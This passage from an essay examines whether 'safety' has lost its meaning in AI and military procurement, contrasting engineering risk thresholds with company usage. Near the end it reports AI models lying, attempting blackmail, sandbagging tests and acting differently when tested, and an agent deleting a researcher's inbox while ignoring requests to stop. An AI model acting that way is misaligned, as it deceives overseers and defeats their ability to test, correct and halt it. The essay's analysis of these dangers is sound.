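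These changes roughly test Lewis's explanation. If talk of ethics had been crowding out safety work, safety work should have gained when that talk declined, and on the whole it did not. Ethics and safety both seem to compete with speed more than with each other. The test is not conclusive, because less than two years have passed and the same leaders cut both kinds of work. Still, the result fits the explanations based on cost and incentives better than the one based on vocabulary.

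### Has "safety" lost its meaning?

Khlaaf and Myers West make almost the opposite complaint to Lewis's. They argue that AI companies have taken over the language of safety itself and use it in a weaker sense. Military officials who hear familiar terms may then approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

| Term | As safety engineers use it | As AI companies often use it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from unacceptable risk to people, the environment or important equipment, in a particular use | Keeping a model in line with human goals, or stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading |
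| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for one use in one setting | A basis for setting targets, or an argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond | Trying to make a model produce harmful output, then adjusting its safeguards |

Most of their evidence comes from what companies have published. Google DeepMind, for instance, describes a target "set based on a safety case". A safety engineer would consider this backwards, since a safety case should show that a system meets a target somebody has already chosen. In other documents, companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying how many deaths would count as one.

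Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with nuclear power, where public bodies helped decide how much risk was acceptable before engineers showed that a plant met the limit. Chauncey Starr, who pioneered this kind of analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. In other industries, engineers grade safety functions by how often they may fail. A device at the lowest grade may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest grade less than once in 10,000. An alert that missed one ambulance in 20 would reach only the lowest grade.

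They also reject average human performance as a standard, although the Defense Innovation Board had suggested comparing AI with people. AI fails differently from people, so a program could make half as many mistakes as a human analyst and still miss every ambulance.

Their main military example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to find ways of evaluating generative AI. They say the task force tested models' general capabilities instead of starting from traditional safety practice. It ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

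They add that the looser meaning makes safety easier to dismiss. Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety", although the reliability of those plants depends in large part on safety engineering.

A good reply is that some of the companies' methods target dangers that older methods would miss. Scharre notes that AI models have lied, tried to blackmail users and deliberately underperformed in tests, which makes them "a new kind of insider threat". Outside testing, an AI agent deleted a Meta safety researcher's inbox and ignored requests to stop. Ordinary testing relies on a system behaving in the field roughly as it did on the range, so it may miss a model that behaves differently when tested. Khlaaf and Myers West treated such dangers as speculative in 2025, which is now harder to defend.

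The public record also only partly supports their argument. The department's own tests of Claude were closer to ordinary military testing than to accepting a company's safety case. But neither those tests nor CDAO's exercise with clinicians has a published pass mark.

Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is therefore stronger on thresholds than on the companies' methods. They mention recent work by safety engineers that adapts safety cases to general-purpose AI, but object that it still leaves AI advisers to decide how much risk is acceptable. They want governments to set the limits after public debate, and admit that this could take years or even decades, while the Pentagon currently aims to get a new model to its users in 30 days.
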